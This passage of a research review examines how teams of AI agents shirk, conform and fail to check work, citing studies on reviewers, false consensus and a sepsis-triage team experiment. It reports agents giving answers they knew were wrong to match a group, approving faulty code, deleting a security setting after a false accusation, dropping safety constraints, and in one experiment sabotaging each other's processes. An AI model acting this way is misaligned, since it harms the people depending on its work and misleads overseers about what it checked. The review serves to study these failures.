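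### Right reasoning, wrong answer

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* makes the most direct claim that agents skip work to follow a group, based on 22,500 runs with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had to find an identifier by following three linked facts through a long system log. The prompt always contained a wrong identifier, presented as an unverified guess. In most runs, it also named up to five AI auditors, which existed only as text in the prompt, who would correct the model's errors. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt also stated that they had already agreed unanimously on the wrong identifier.

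The researchers use their own terms for their results. "Agentic sovereignty" is how often the model gives the right identifier, and the "loafing rate" is how often it adopts the wrong one. The "interaction depth limit" is the smallest number of auditors at which accuracy falls below one half. The table gives accuracy by number of auditors. The researchers used the well-known benchmarks GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge only as sources of background text.

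| Model and background text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

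Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a loafing rate of zero in every condition. It often failed on the Multi-Challenge text, but just as often without auditors.

"Bystander effect" is a doubtful name for this pattern. If the model became less careful because it shared responsibility, a single auditor who will catch mistakes should already have that effect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and text, one auditor changed accuracy by at most 0.04. Accuracy collapsed when the prompt announced a consensus, and adding more auditors after that usually raised it slightly. The exception to the one-auditor result is GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, where accuracy fell to 0.25 although the model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of runs. The researchers describe this as disengaging from the task, and it is the study's most likely case of a model skipping work.

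In other cases, they argue, the model worked out the right answer and then misreported it. They had another model score each written answer out of 5 for how many of the relevant facts it cited, then divided the score by 5. For GPT-5.4 on the SWE-bench text with two auditors, the result was 0.68, while accuracy was 0.23. They call this difference a "sovereignty gap" and a large one an "alignment hallucination", meaning that the model reasons correctly but gives the wrong answer to satisfy the group.

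Some runs probably did go this way, but 0.68 is an average grade for citing evidence, not the share of runs with correct reasoning. A run that cites two facts and never reaches the third raises the average without finding the answer. An answer that cites nothing still scores 0.2, because the scale starts at 1. On the GAIA text, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.21 without auditors although it was always right, so it must have found the identifier without writing out the steps. It scored the same with two auditors, when it was usually wrong, so its written reasoning on this text can't show whether it skipped the work.

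The auditors' consensus was wrong every time, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 would follow a correct consensus more readily than a false one. Announcing the consensus also presented an unverified guess as the unanimous verdict of several capable models, which a model could reasonably treat as evidence.

The researchers suggest that models adopt the wrong answer to save computational effort, but they neither measured that effort nor penalized it. Their own data give a reason to doubt this explanation. On the GAIA text, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT as the two auditors, and 61% when it listed GPT first, although following the consensus saves the same amount of work in either order. A better test would vary a stated penalty for each lookup, or have software supply the three facts already linked. If the model was given the correct identifier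 this way and still adopted the wrong one, saving effort could not be the reason.

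## Do reviewing agents check the work they approve?

Skipped work should be easiest to see in a reviewer, since its only job is to check. Correcting an error through review takes five steps: the reviewer inspects the evidence, detects the error, rejects the work and proposes a repair, and the agent that did the work adopts the repair. A rubber-stamping reviewer skips the first step, while one that runs the code but misses the bug fails at the second. Even if the reviewer finds the error and explains it correctly, the error remains if the other agent ignores the explanation.

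An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer checked the work. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 pieces of work and approve 97. The first batch contains three errors, and its reviewer finds and rejects all three. The second contains 30 errors, and its reviewer rejects three pieces at random without opening any, so it approves about 29 errors.

An operator can distinguish a reviewer that checks work from an idle one by planting known errors. An idle reviewer that rejects 3% of all work, right or wrong, will probably catch at most one error out of 20. The share of wrong work that a reviewer approves is its false approval rate. A low rate isn't enough, because a reviewer that rejects everything never approves an error. A reviewer is informative only if it rejects wrong work more often than correct work, which the idle reviewer doesn't do. The operator can also compare answers before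 and after review and count how many changed for better or worse. These measures don't show whether the reviewer looked at the work, which takes a record of what it opened and ran.

### Reviewers that look but can't tell

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) collected both kinds of evidence in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had ten models produce a total of 21,800 reviews of changes to Python projects. The changes came in pairs, one correct and one wrong, written by the same model for the same request. Hidden tests had established which was correct. Reviewers saw one version at a time and could write and run their own tests. The table shows six of the ten reviewing models.

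| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected wrong and correct code about equally often, but its verdicts weren't random. It correctly told apart only 9% of the pairs, whereas it would have told apart about a quarter by guessing at random with the same rejection rates. It must have given both versions the same verdict in roughly five pairs out of six, probably because it was reacting to something they shared, such as an ambiguous request, and not to the error.

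These reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes the results by no more than two percentage points. But even Claude Opus 5.5's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs. This suggests that the reviewers were unable to catch the errors, at least errors of this kind, which are harder than average because the agents that made them had already submitted the code as finished. Reviewers would probably do better on ordinary mistakes.

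Lack of skill explains why a reviewer can't tell good work from bad, but not whether it approves or rejects too much. On the same code, the seven models from Anthropic, Zhipu and Moonshot leaned heavily towards approval, while the three from OpenAI rejected about half of the correct work. Agreeableness might explain the seven lenient models but not the three strict ones, so it seems more likely that training sets how much doubt a model needs before it rejects something.

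A reward for finding faults would change that threshold. Suppose a reviewer gains g for rejecting wrong work, loses l for rejecting correct work, and thinks the work is wrong with probability q. It does best to reject when qg > (1 − q)l, or q > l/(g + l). Raising g makes a lenient reviewer stricter. But if q is about the same for wrong and correct work, the reviewer will reject more of both. The reward improves the review only if it leads to better checks. Cuadron and Gupta didn't vary what reviewers stood to gain, so it is unclear whether a reward would have that effect.

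A reliable outside check did help, because many of these agents could fix their mistakes once they knew about them. When the hidden tests found a fault and the agent received only a message that verification had failed, it repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 30% without the message.

### What happens after a rejection?

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tracked what happened to the final answer after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer without access to the correct answer then read each problem and the end of Gemini's solution, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

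Three models reviewed the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from a different family; and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. Tanveer sorted the rejections by their effect on the answer. A repair turns a wrong answer into the right one, damage does the reverse, and a wrong correction replaces one wrong answer with another. If the answer stays the same, Gemini has in effect ignored the critique.

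| | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Repair | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong correction | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Critique ignored, answer wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Critique ignored, answer right | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answers after review | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

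Review by gpt-oss-20b added 12 correct answers and made no correct answer wrong, though it used more than five times as many tokens as no review. The gain of six from self-review could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two reviewers' final scores.

Llama comes closest to a rubber stamp. It doubled the cost, accepted 46 of the 48 wrong solutions and changed no answers. In one review, it restated the reasoning behind an answer of 6 and declared it correct, when the right answer was 133. Llama can't do the mathematics, which is enough to explain why it found no errors. That doesn't explain why it approved solutions it couldn't follow, but the format gave it no way to say that it couldn't tell. It also seems sensitive to the prompt, because it returned mostly empty text with an earlier, longer version.

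Self-review turned only three of 100 answers from right to wrong, mainly because Gemini rarely acted on its mistaken rejections. It wrongly rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers but left 15 of them unchanged when it revised. The three it changed all became wrong. If the other 15 had also become wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, well below the score without review.

One might suppose that Gemini was blind to its own errors, but it caught 85% of them, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b. Subtracting the share of correct answers that each rejected (35% and 2%) leaves 50 and 54 percentage points, so the two were about equally good at telling right from wrong. Gemini was much quicker to reject. (The figure for gpt-oss-20b is probably too low, because 16% of its reviews were cut short by a usage limit and counted as acceptances.)

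The larger problem with self-review was fixing the wrong answers. Gemini rejected 41 of its wrong answers and fixed nine, which is unsurprising because it had already failed to solve those problems. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports the same pattern more widely. How often an agent detects an error depends on the model, the task and how strongly the prompt pushes it to revise. But when an agent revises its answer to a non-trivial problem, the new answer is wrong more than half the time. In Tanveer's experiment, 26 of the 35 answers changed after Gemini's own critiques were wrong, as were 12 of the 24 changed after critiques from gpt-oss-20b.

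It is not clear why gpt-oss-20b was the better reviewer. It may be better at this kind of mathematics, and its critiques may have supplied the answers, but Tanveer doesn't report how many of the problems it can solve alone. Tanveer also didn't have Gemini revise its answers without a critique. Hao and colleagues found that agents often change their answers when they merely reconsider them, so some of the 12 repairs might have happened without the review.

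### Shared blind spots

Cuadron and Gupta's three GPT reviewers provide better evidence that a model tends to miss its own mistakes when it reviews code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong code, but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also accepted their own correct code more often than other models' correct code. Nothing in the files identified the author, so the reviewers weren't knowingly favouring themselves. More likely, a model that misreads a request writes tests with the same misreading, and its own code passes them. The other seven models showed a smaller effect or none, but they accepted so much wrong code from every model that there was little room for a difference.

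Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), an account of one person's search for software vulnerabilities with teams of agents, reports that more than 80 agents endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability, which a single test refuted. The paper suggests that the agents shared assumptions from their training data. Agents on the same project also unanimously dismissed a real vulnerability, which was kept only because the person in charge overruled them.

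Using a checker from another model family doesn't reliably solve the problem, however. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested a language-model checker on top of fixed rules and found that it reduced high-severity errors by roughly three to four percentage points. In one case, the agent and its checker were the same model, and replacing the checker with a larger model from another developer lowered the error rate by 2.1 points. The uncertainty range ran from a 10-point fall to a 5.9-point rise, so the test can't rule out a sizeable benefit or a modest harm.

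### Discussion in place of review

In medical multi-agent systems, discussion is meant to serve as review. Agents with roles such as radiologist or surgeon analyse a case and comment on one another's analyses, and in most systems a coordinating agent combines the results. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined how much checking the agents do. The researchers drew up a list of ten common failures from 3,600 logs, 720 of which they coded in detail. They then had Gemini 3 Flash look for these failures while six systems worked through 14,400 cases made up of exam questions, research questions and medical images.

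Agents repeated their initial views at least once in 98.42% of the 9,815 cases that had a later discussion step to examine. Cases averaged more than three checks each, which pushes this figure up. Counting each check separately gives 86.89%. Clinical experts reviewed 40 of the auditor's verdicts on repetition, and their corrections suggest a rate nearer 75%. That is still high, but repeating a view isn't necessarily a failure to check it, because an agent that looked again and found nothing new might write much the same thing.

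The audit also found that in 28.76% of cases, the coordinating agent relied on who had given an answer, or on how technical it sounded, without checking the case. For one pelvic scan, two specialists chose the same answer, but the coordinator adopted a different one because it came from the agent labelled as the radiologist. In 5.11% of cases, the system kept a wrong majority answer although a minority had the right one. On a brain scan, the radiology agent noticed enlarged ventricles, but the coordinator sided with the two agents that had called them normal.

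These rates are probably too high as well, since the experts rejected seven of the 20 instances of reliance on authority they reviewed and six of the 20 instances of a suppressed minority. Zhu and colleagues report that reliance on authority rose from 35% in the first round of combining the agents' views to 69% in the third. But systems usually go to a third round because the agents still disagree, so later rounds contain a larger share of disputed cases. The rise needn't mean that coordinators become less careful.

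All the agents in each system were copies of one model working from the same case. Calling one a radiologist gives it no new information, so shared blind spots could produce most of the repetition even without a tendency to agree. Agreeableness could also produce it, and the audit didn't vary instructions or rewards in a way that would separate the two causes. One system, HealthcareAgent, assigns supervisors to look for medical errors and other risks. They repeated earlier views in 70% of checks, compared with 90% to 96% in three of the other systems. This suggests that assigning an agent to find faults may help it say something new. But HealthcareAgent was still less accurate than a single copy of the same model in 18 of 24 comparisons.

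Asking for an opinion may itself invite agreement. Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compared conversations among agents solving a problem with those of human groups. When an agent asked its peers for their opinions, the peers quickly agreed and skipped the critical discussion that people typically have. Knop and colleagues call this "affirmation-first" and distinguish it from the interpersonal pressure that produces similar results in human groups. Trained agreeableness is a good candidate explanation, because it would make an agent affirm a proposal even without pressure. But peers would also agree quickly if they found no problem with the proposal.

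### Giving in to false criticism

An agent that accepts criticism too readily can turn a mistaken review into damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which an agent's finished work is correct but is blamed for a later problem. The accusation may come from a manager, a teammate or a file in the project, and it doesn't say what to change. The project contains good reasons to leave the work alone, but the evidence that would settle the matter is in an outside system the agent can't reach. The right response is to keep the work and ask for that evidence.

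In one task, a manager blames a certificate mismatch on an approved security certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting even though it recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that the deletion would disable secure connections to the site. Mao and colleagues measured the harm by replaying 60 connections, all of which fail without the setting.

In tests of 14 models, false accusations led to damage in 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. A missing reward for finding faults can't explain this, since these agents were too willing to find fault with their own work. In 59% of its damaging runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence for leaving the work alone before doing the damage. In 95% of its damaging runs, Qwen-3.5-9B, one of the weakest models, instead accepted blame without fully using that evidence.

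Agreeableness is the most natural explanation for the stronger models' behavior, especially because harm was greatest when the accusation carried a manager's authority. But an agent may also have taken the accusation as an order, or assumed that the manager knew something it didn't. That assumption is often reasonable at work, though it doesn't justify an irreversible change.

False alarms did much less harm in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. They randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct code had failed verification, and the code still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies, so the difference must come largely from the situation. The coding agents could run the code again, and the message didn't identify a particular fault. Mao and colleagues deliberately made the accusation impossible to check. False criticism may therefore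 do the most harm when the agent has no way to test it.

Mao and colleagues prevented much of the damage by telling agents not to undo verified work unless they had new evidence that they could check in the project. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. The rule gave the agents no new abilities, so inability can't explain most of the failures. A software gate reduced the share to 11% by blocking irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in. However, every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have had a perfect score. Mao and colleagues didn't test whether agents given the rule would still correct their work when the criticism was justified.

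## Why do tasks and safety checks go undone in teams with assigned roles?

When a team divides a task into roles, a necessary job, such as running the finished program on real data, may not belong to any of them. The team can then fail even if every agent does its own part properly. A reviewer may not notice the missing job because it can only check the work that reaches it.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, compiled the best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. They derived their categories from a close reading of 150 transcripts, then applied them to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks. The 14 types of failure fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. Five of the types resemble shirking.

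| Type of failure | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong check of the result | 9.1% |
| Missing or incomplete check | 8.2% |
| Stopping before the task is finished | 6.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Ignoring the assigned role | 1.5% |

These types make up about 27% of the labelled failures, and most of that comes from missing or faulty checks. Withholding information, which Yadav and colleagues suspected in o3, accounts for less than 1%.

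The labels describe what an agent did, not why. A tester that approves a program after checking only that it starts gets the same label whether it lacks skill or instructions, trusts the programmer, or is saving effort. Cemri and colleagues note that the same behaviour can have different root causes.

The labels behind these percentages are also not fully reliable. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models acting as judges disagreed about why a run had failed, even when they had identical inputs and definitions of failure. An agent can also check badly and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents carrying out investigations and found incorrect verification in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

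A label also doesn't show that the team contributed to the failure. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists ending turns before the work is done among the behaviours developers may notice in the model. An agent presumably does this even when it has no teammates to rely on.

Changing the team and running the task again is more informative. Cemri and colleagues redesigned the team and raised success by 9.4% in one test and 15.6% in another, so at least some of the failures came from how the system organised its work.

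### Work that falls between agents

Later studies also found that teams left many tasks unfinished. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game and gave each agent different skills and equipment. In one task, miners must supply a smelter, which makes the iron bars that smiths need to forge swords. Each agent takes one action per round and can coordinate with the others only through chat. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the 100 main tasks.

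Shu and colleagues report that 32% of Gemini's actions contributed to success, but their measure counts every action in a failed task as wasted. Gemini completed 52% of its tasks, and 61% of its actions in those tasks contributed. Multiplying these two percentages gives almost exactly 32%. The low figure therefore reflects the failure rate as much as wasted effort, and does not by itself show widespread idling.

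Judging by their messages, the agents often lost track of each other. Of 61 faulty messages from Gemini 3 Flash, 23 were out of date or redundant, which was the most common fault. In one, an agent asked whether a wizard had the sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made. In seven messages, an agent declared a task finished too early. One agent announced that all seven pieces of jewellery were ready before the ring jeweller had acted. An agent might do this to avoid work, or because it had misjudged its teammate's progress.

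A single agent with every role and item completed only 28.6% of tasks. This doesn't show that agents worked harder in teams, because one agent taking one action per round presumably gets far fewer actions than a team does. When one agent could read all messages and coordinate the others, success was 60%, compared with 54.3% for ordinary teams. These percentages appear to come from a subset of 35 tasks, so the gain may be only two tasks.

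Jobs are even easier to drop when agents work for different people or organisations and keep their files private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) identifies 20 types of failure from more than 2,500 runs of such systems, in four categories: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

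In the legal tasks, a lead agent had to prepare a document using material that specialist agents held. Lead agents could look up the specialists in a directory, but often contacted none of them. In one antitrust report, the lead listed an expert's report as not provided, although it had never asked the agent that had it. Other leads asked, but submitted their work before the replies arrived.

Whether a lead asked other agents for information depended mainly on the wording of its task. Leads tended to contact other agents when the task named the documents those agents held, but not when they had to notice for themselves that they were missing information. Inability is an unlikely explanation, since the leads evidently could send messages. Saving effort is also unlikely, since nothing suggests that sending a message took less effort when the task named the documents. Abrahamsson and colleagues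 similarly found that a routine reminder determined whether agents looked at a shared store.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source on its own initiative. Because its browser tool was switched off, one agent reported that it had no access to web pages, though it could have fetched them with a script. A mistaken report like this can lead the whole team to stop trying. These failures occurred with several current models, but the study doesn't establish how common they are in general.

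In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. To add code to the shared version, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of theirs, in some cases mainly by avoiding shared files.

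The agents weren't idle, since they opened hundreds of pull requests, but they neglected the work of fitting their changes together. Newer models did much better, while assigning roles changed little, so lack of ability seems a better explanation here than unassigned work. Similarity between the agents may add to the problem, because copies of one model may all choose the same job and leave others undone, even if every agent is willing to work. In an early version of the experiment, Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents had created code branches with exactly the same name.

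### A sepsis program built by one agent or nine

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams the same 12 tasks, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones than the same model working alone.

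Their transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split a task into parts, and agents tended to drop any constraint missing from the description of their part. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that would maximise misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues suggested that each agent assumes safety is someone else's responsibility. But with Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on most tasks and persisted on one, and the GPT models showed no consistent gap.

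*Aligning AI Teams* tests this suggestion with five Claude models. The main task is to write a program that reads intensive-care records and decides whether to treat each patient for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or discharge them. The agents get 400 labelled records, and the researchers test the program on 100 others, including 28 sepsis cases. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

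The agents know that the program should catch 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient, but no program can do both, so they have to choose a compromise. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program treats nobody by mistake. Staying within $1,000 means treating at most 14 patients, which leaves at least half of the cases untreated. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches.

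In the single-agent control, one coder writes the whole program. A second control adds two sentences to the coder's prompt saying that it is responsible for the system's safety, which allows a fairer comparison with remedies whose prompts also mention safety.

The ordinary team has a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager splits the program into eight modules and gives one to each coder. All nine can run commands in a shared workspace, but only the coders can edit files, and they can't message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

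The team's safety score was lower than the single agent's by 59 points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A preference for low costs probably doesn't fully explain Mythos Preview's result. The most successful remedy raised its teams' average score by 84 points. Scores can't exceed 100, so its ordinary teams caught at most 16% of cases on average. Treating 14 patients chosen at random would stay within the budget and catch 14% on average. A team that put cost first but had a working program should have done much better than that. Many of these programs were probably faulty, and no agent fixed them.

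The ranking of models changes on the other tasks. In one, agents write a program that recommends 50 out of 90 news articles. Half of the articles are misinformation, including most of those with the most views. The safety score is the share of recommended articles that are legitimate. The gap between the team and the single agent was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points. The other four models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below the single agent.

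In ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than the single agent. Opus 4.7 teams sometimes did, and the other models showed smaller gaps. These comparisons exclude runs without a scored proposal, including 124 of the 150 runs in which Sonnet 4.6 worked alone under business-first prompts. If many of the excluded runs were refusals, the comparisons omit the single agent's most cautious behaviour and understate the gap.

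### Did anyone test the whole program?

A coder that works on one module may never run the whole program. Even if it sees the program fail, it may do nothing because the fault lies outside its module.

To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data (T), observed harm to patients, such as many missed cases (D), and tried to fix it (F). It had to support each positive answer with a quotation.

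Mythos Preview teams tested the program less often than the single agent, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did. Results for the other models were similar. A team counted as having tested if any one of its nine agents did, so it had more chances to meet this criterion than the single agent.

The researchers then fitted a regression to 1,054 sepsis runs to see how much of the gap these steps account for:

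safety score = model + arrangement + b_T × T + b_D × D + b_F × F

T, D and F are each 1 if the step happened and 0 if it didn't. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage over the team is 24.1 points when the regression includes none of them. It falls to 18.4 with T, to 16.8 with T and D, and to 3.9 with all three, which is small enough to be chance. The three steps therefore account for (24.1 − 3.9)/24.1, or 84%, of the gap.

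The biggest drop comes when F is added. An agent can only fix a harm that somebody has discovered, so F also reflects whether the earlier steps took place. In ordinary teams, agents discovered harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs, so the drop doesn't mean that agents usually saw the problem and ignored it.

The estimate for b_D is −17.6 points, probably because agents discover harm mostly in programs that are doing badly, rather than because discovering harm makes a program less safe. The estimate for b_F is +35.8 points.

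As the researchers acknowledge, the 84% isn't a causal estimate. They assigned the arrangements at random, but the agents decided whether to test and fix, so runs in which an agent tested may have differed in other ways. Fixing is also closely tied to the safety score, because an agent that responds to missed cases will usually make the program treat more patients, which raises the score almost automatically. And Sonnet 4.6 had each run's final result before it read the transcripts, which may have affected its findings, although it was instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome.

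On the recommender task, the same three steps account for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance, so something other than missing tests must explain most of it. Agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs, and in none of the runs with Mythos Preview.

Results from an earlier version of Shen and colleagues' task may help explain the failure. A single Opus 4.1 agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams used a language model without such safeguards in 37 of 50. These teams left out a protection when designing the program, so the failure began before there was a complete program to test.

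### Which remedies worked?

The most successful remedies made one agent responsible for the whole program. In one, the manager appointed one of the eight coders as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and able to change any file. The researchers also tried having the manager write safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and giving all nine agents a group chat.

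The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team. The first five columns of figures are for the sepsis task, and the last is the average for all models on the recommender.

| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
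| Safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Written specification | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, a team with both a lead and a specification scored higher than the single agent with every model except Opus 4.7, where it came within 7 points. The ranking of the remedies was similar in the worst runs. A lead alone helped less consistently and did not help Opus 4.1. On the recommender, the average gain from a lead alone was 1.5 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, while a lead and a specification together recovered about two thirds of the gap.

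The specification seems to work differently from the lead. On the sepsis task it raised scores by 15.2 points on average, but it didn't make agents test more or find more harm, and the three steps account for only 6% of its effect. The researchers infer that it made coders more cautious in their own modules. This could explain why adding the specification helped teams that already had a lead, since the lead addresses faults in the complete program and the specification affects how coders build the parts.

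In the consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team filled the role of the safety lead. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than the single agent, and adding a safety document improved the proposals further.

Peer review didn't reliably help, whether dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager did it. The researchers tried each form with an ordinary prompt and with one that asked reviewers to test the safety of the whole system. The reviewers may have been unable to judge the work, as in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. They also reviewed one module at a time, perhaps before the others were ready, and a module can do exactly what the manager asked even if the whole program misses most sepsis cases.

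Telling every coder that it was responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, and this result is the most informative about the cause. Each of the eight coders' prompts made it personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and told it to fix any problem it saw, whichever module the problem came from. Each coder therefore had much the same duty and authority as a safety lead. That this didn't reliably work suggests the agents needed more than a reminder that safety mattered or permission to edit other agents' files.

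The difference may arise because each coder could still leave the job to the other seven. It may also arise because the manager assigned safety to the lead as a specific task, while the other coders had a general instruction that competed with a module they had to finish. The results fit both explanations.

Agents also need the power to act on what they're responsible for. The gap didn't reliably close when the researchers told coders to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do. In one software release in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

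When software can test the combined result, no agent has to remember to do it. In the Fermat project that Martin and colleagues describe, a computer could check the proof. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that verification happened only where the system enforced it, for example by comparing two results automatically. It would have been useful to include an automatic test of the complete sepsis program among the remedies, to show whether agents repair a fault once they can't avoid seeing it.

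### Free-riding or following instructions?

As the researchers describe them, the prompts did not reward agents for saving effort or penalize them for running tests, and the safety lead apparently gained nothing by doing more. Assigning the job changed the result even though the incentives stayed the same, which fits the explanation that the original instructions had given the job to nobody. Inability is unlikely to explain most of the sepsis gap, since the same models did much better when they worked alone, and some did better still in a team with a lead.

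The researchers call the behaviour diffusion of responsibility. The term fits the sepsis results, but the comparison with human bystanders is loose. No one had told the students who overheard a seizure that helping was someone else's job. In the sepsis team, the manager told each coder to write one module, and developers train models to follow instructions closely.

*Aligning AI Teams* acknowledges that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that goes beyond it can also cause harm. In an Anthropic experiment, for example, three agents that did not know about each other were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages. They soon began to sabotage each other's work, sometimes by disabling accounts or repeatedly killing the others' processes. An operator who wants agents to look beyond their own module therefore has reason to give one of them clear authority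 instead of encouraging all of them to intervene.

Training could also have produced something like an incentive. If it rewarded models for completing their assigned task and never for checking anything else, they may have learned to ignore the rest. But an agent could have this general habit without any tendency to exploit its teammates' work.

Moving from a single agent to the sepsis team adds other agents and also shrinks each agent's assignment from the whole program to one module. None of the arrangements separates these two changes. A better control would give a single agent one module to write, supply the other seven ready-made, and make clear that no other agent is involved. If the agent still didn't test the complete program, the narrow assignment would be enough to explain the failure. If it did, the presence of other agents would have an effect of its own.

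## Does each agent contribute less as the team grows?

Ringelmann's eight rope-pullers managed about half the force they could have produced separately. Psychologists call this loss of output per member the Ringelmann effect. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for the same pattern in debates of up to 30 language-model agents. They measure efficiency per member as

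R(N) = N_eff / N

where N is the number of members and N_eff, the effective team size, is the number of fully productive members who would be worth as much. Eight people who pull with the force of four have an effective team size of 4 and an efficiency of 0.5.

To compare models with people, they fitted two curves to both. The first is R(N) = N^(t − 1). Under this curve, the group's total output grows as N^t, so t = 1 means no loss and t = 0 means the group achieves no more than one member. The second is R(N) = 1/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where a larger ρ means a steeper loss. The last column of the table applies the second curve to a group of six.

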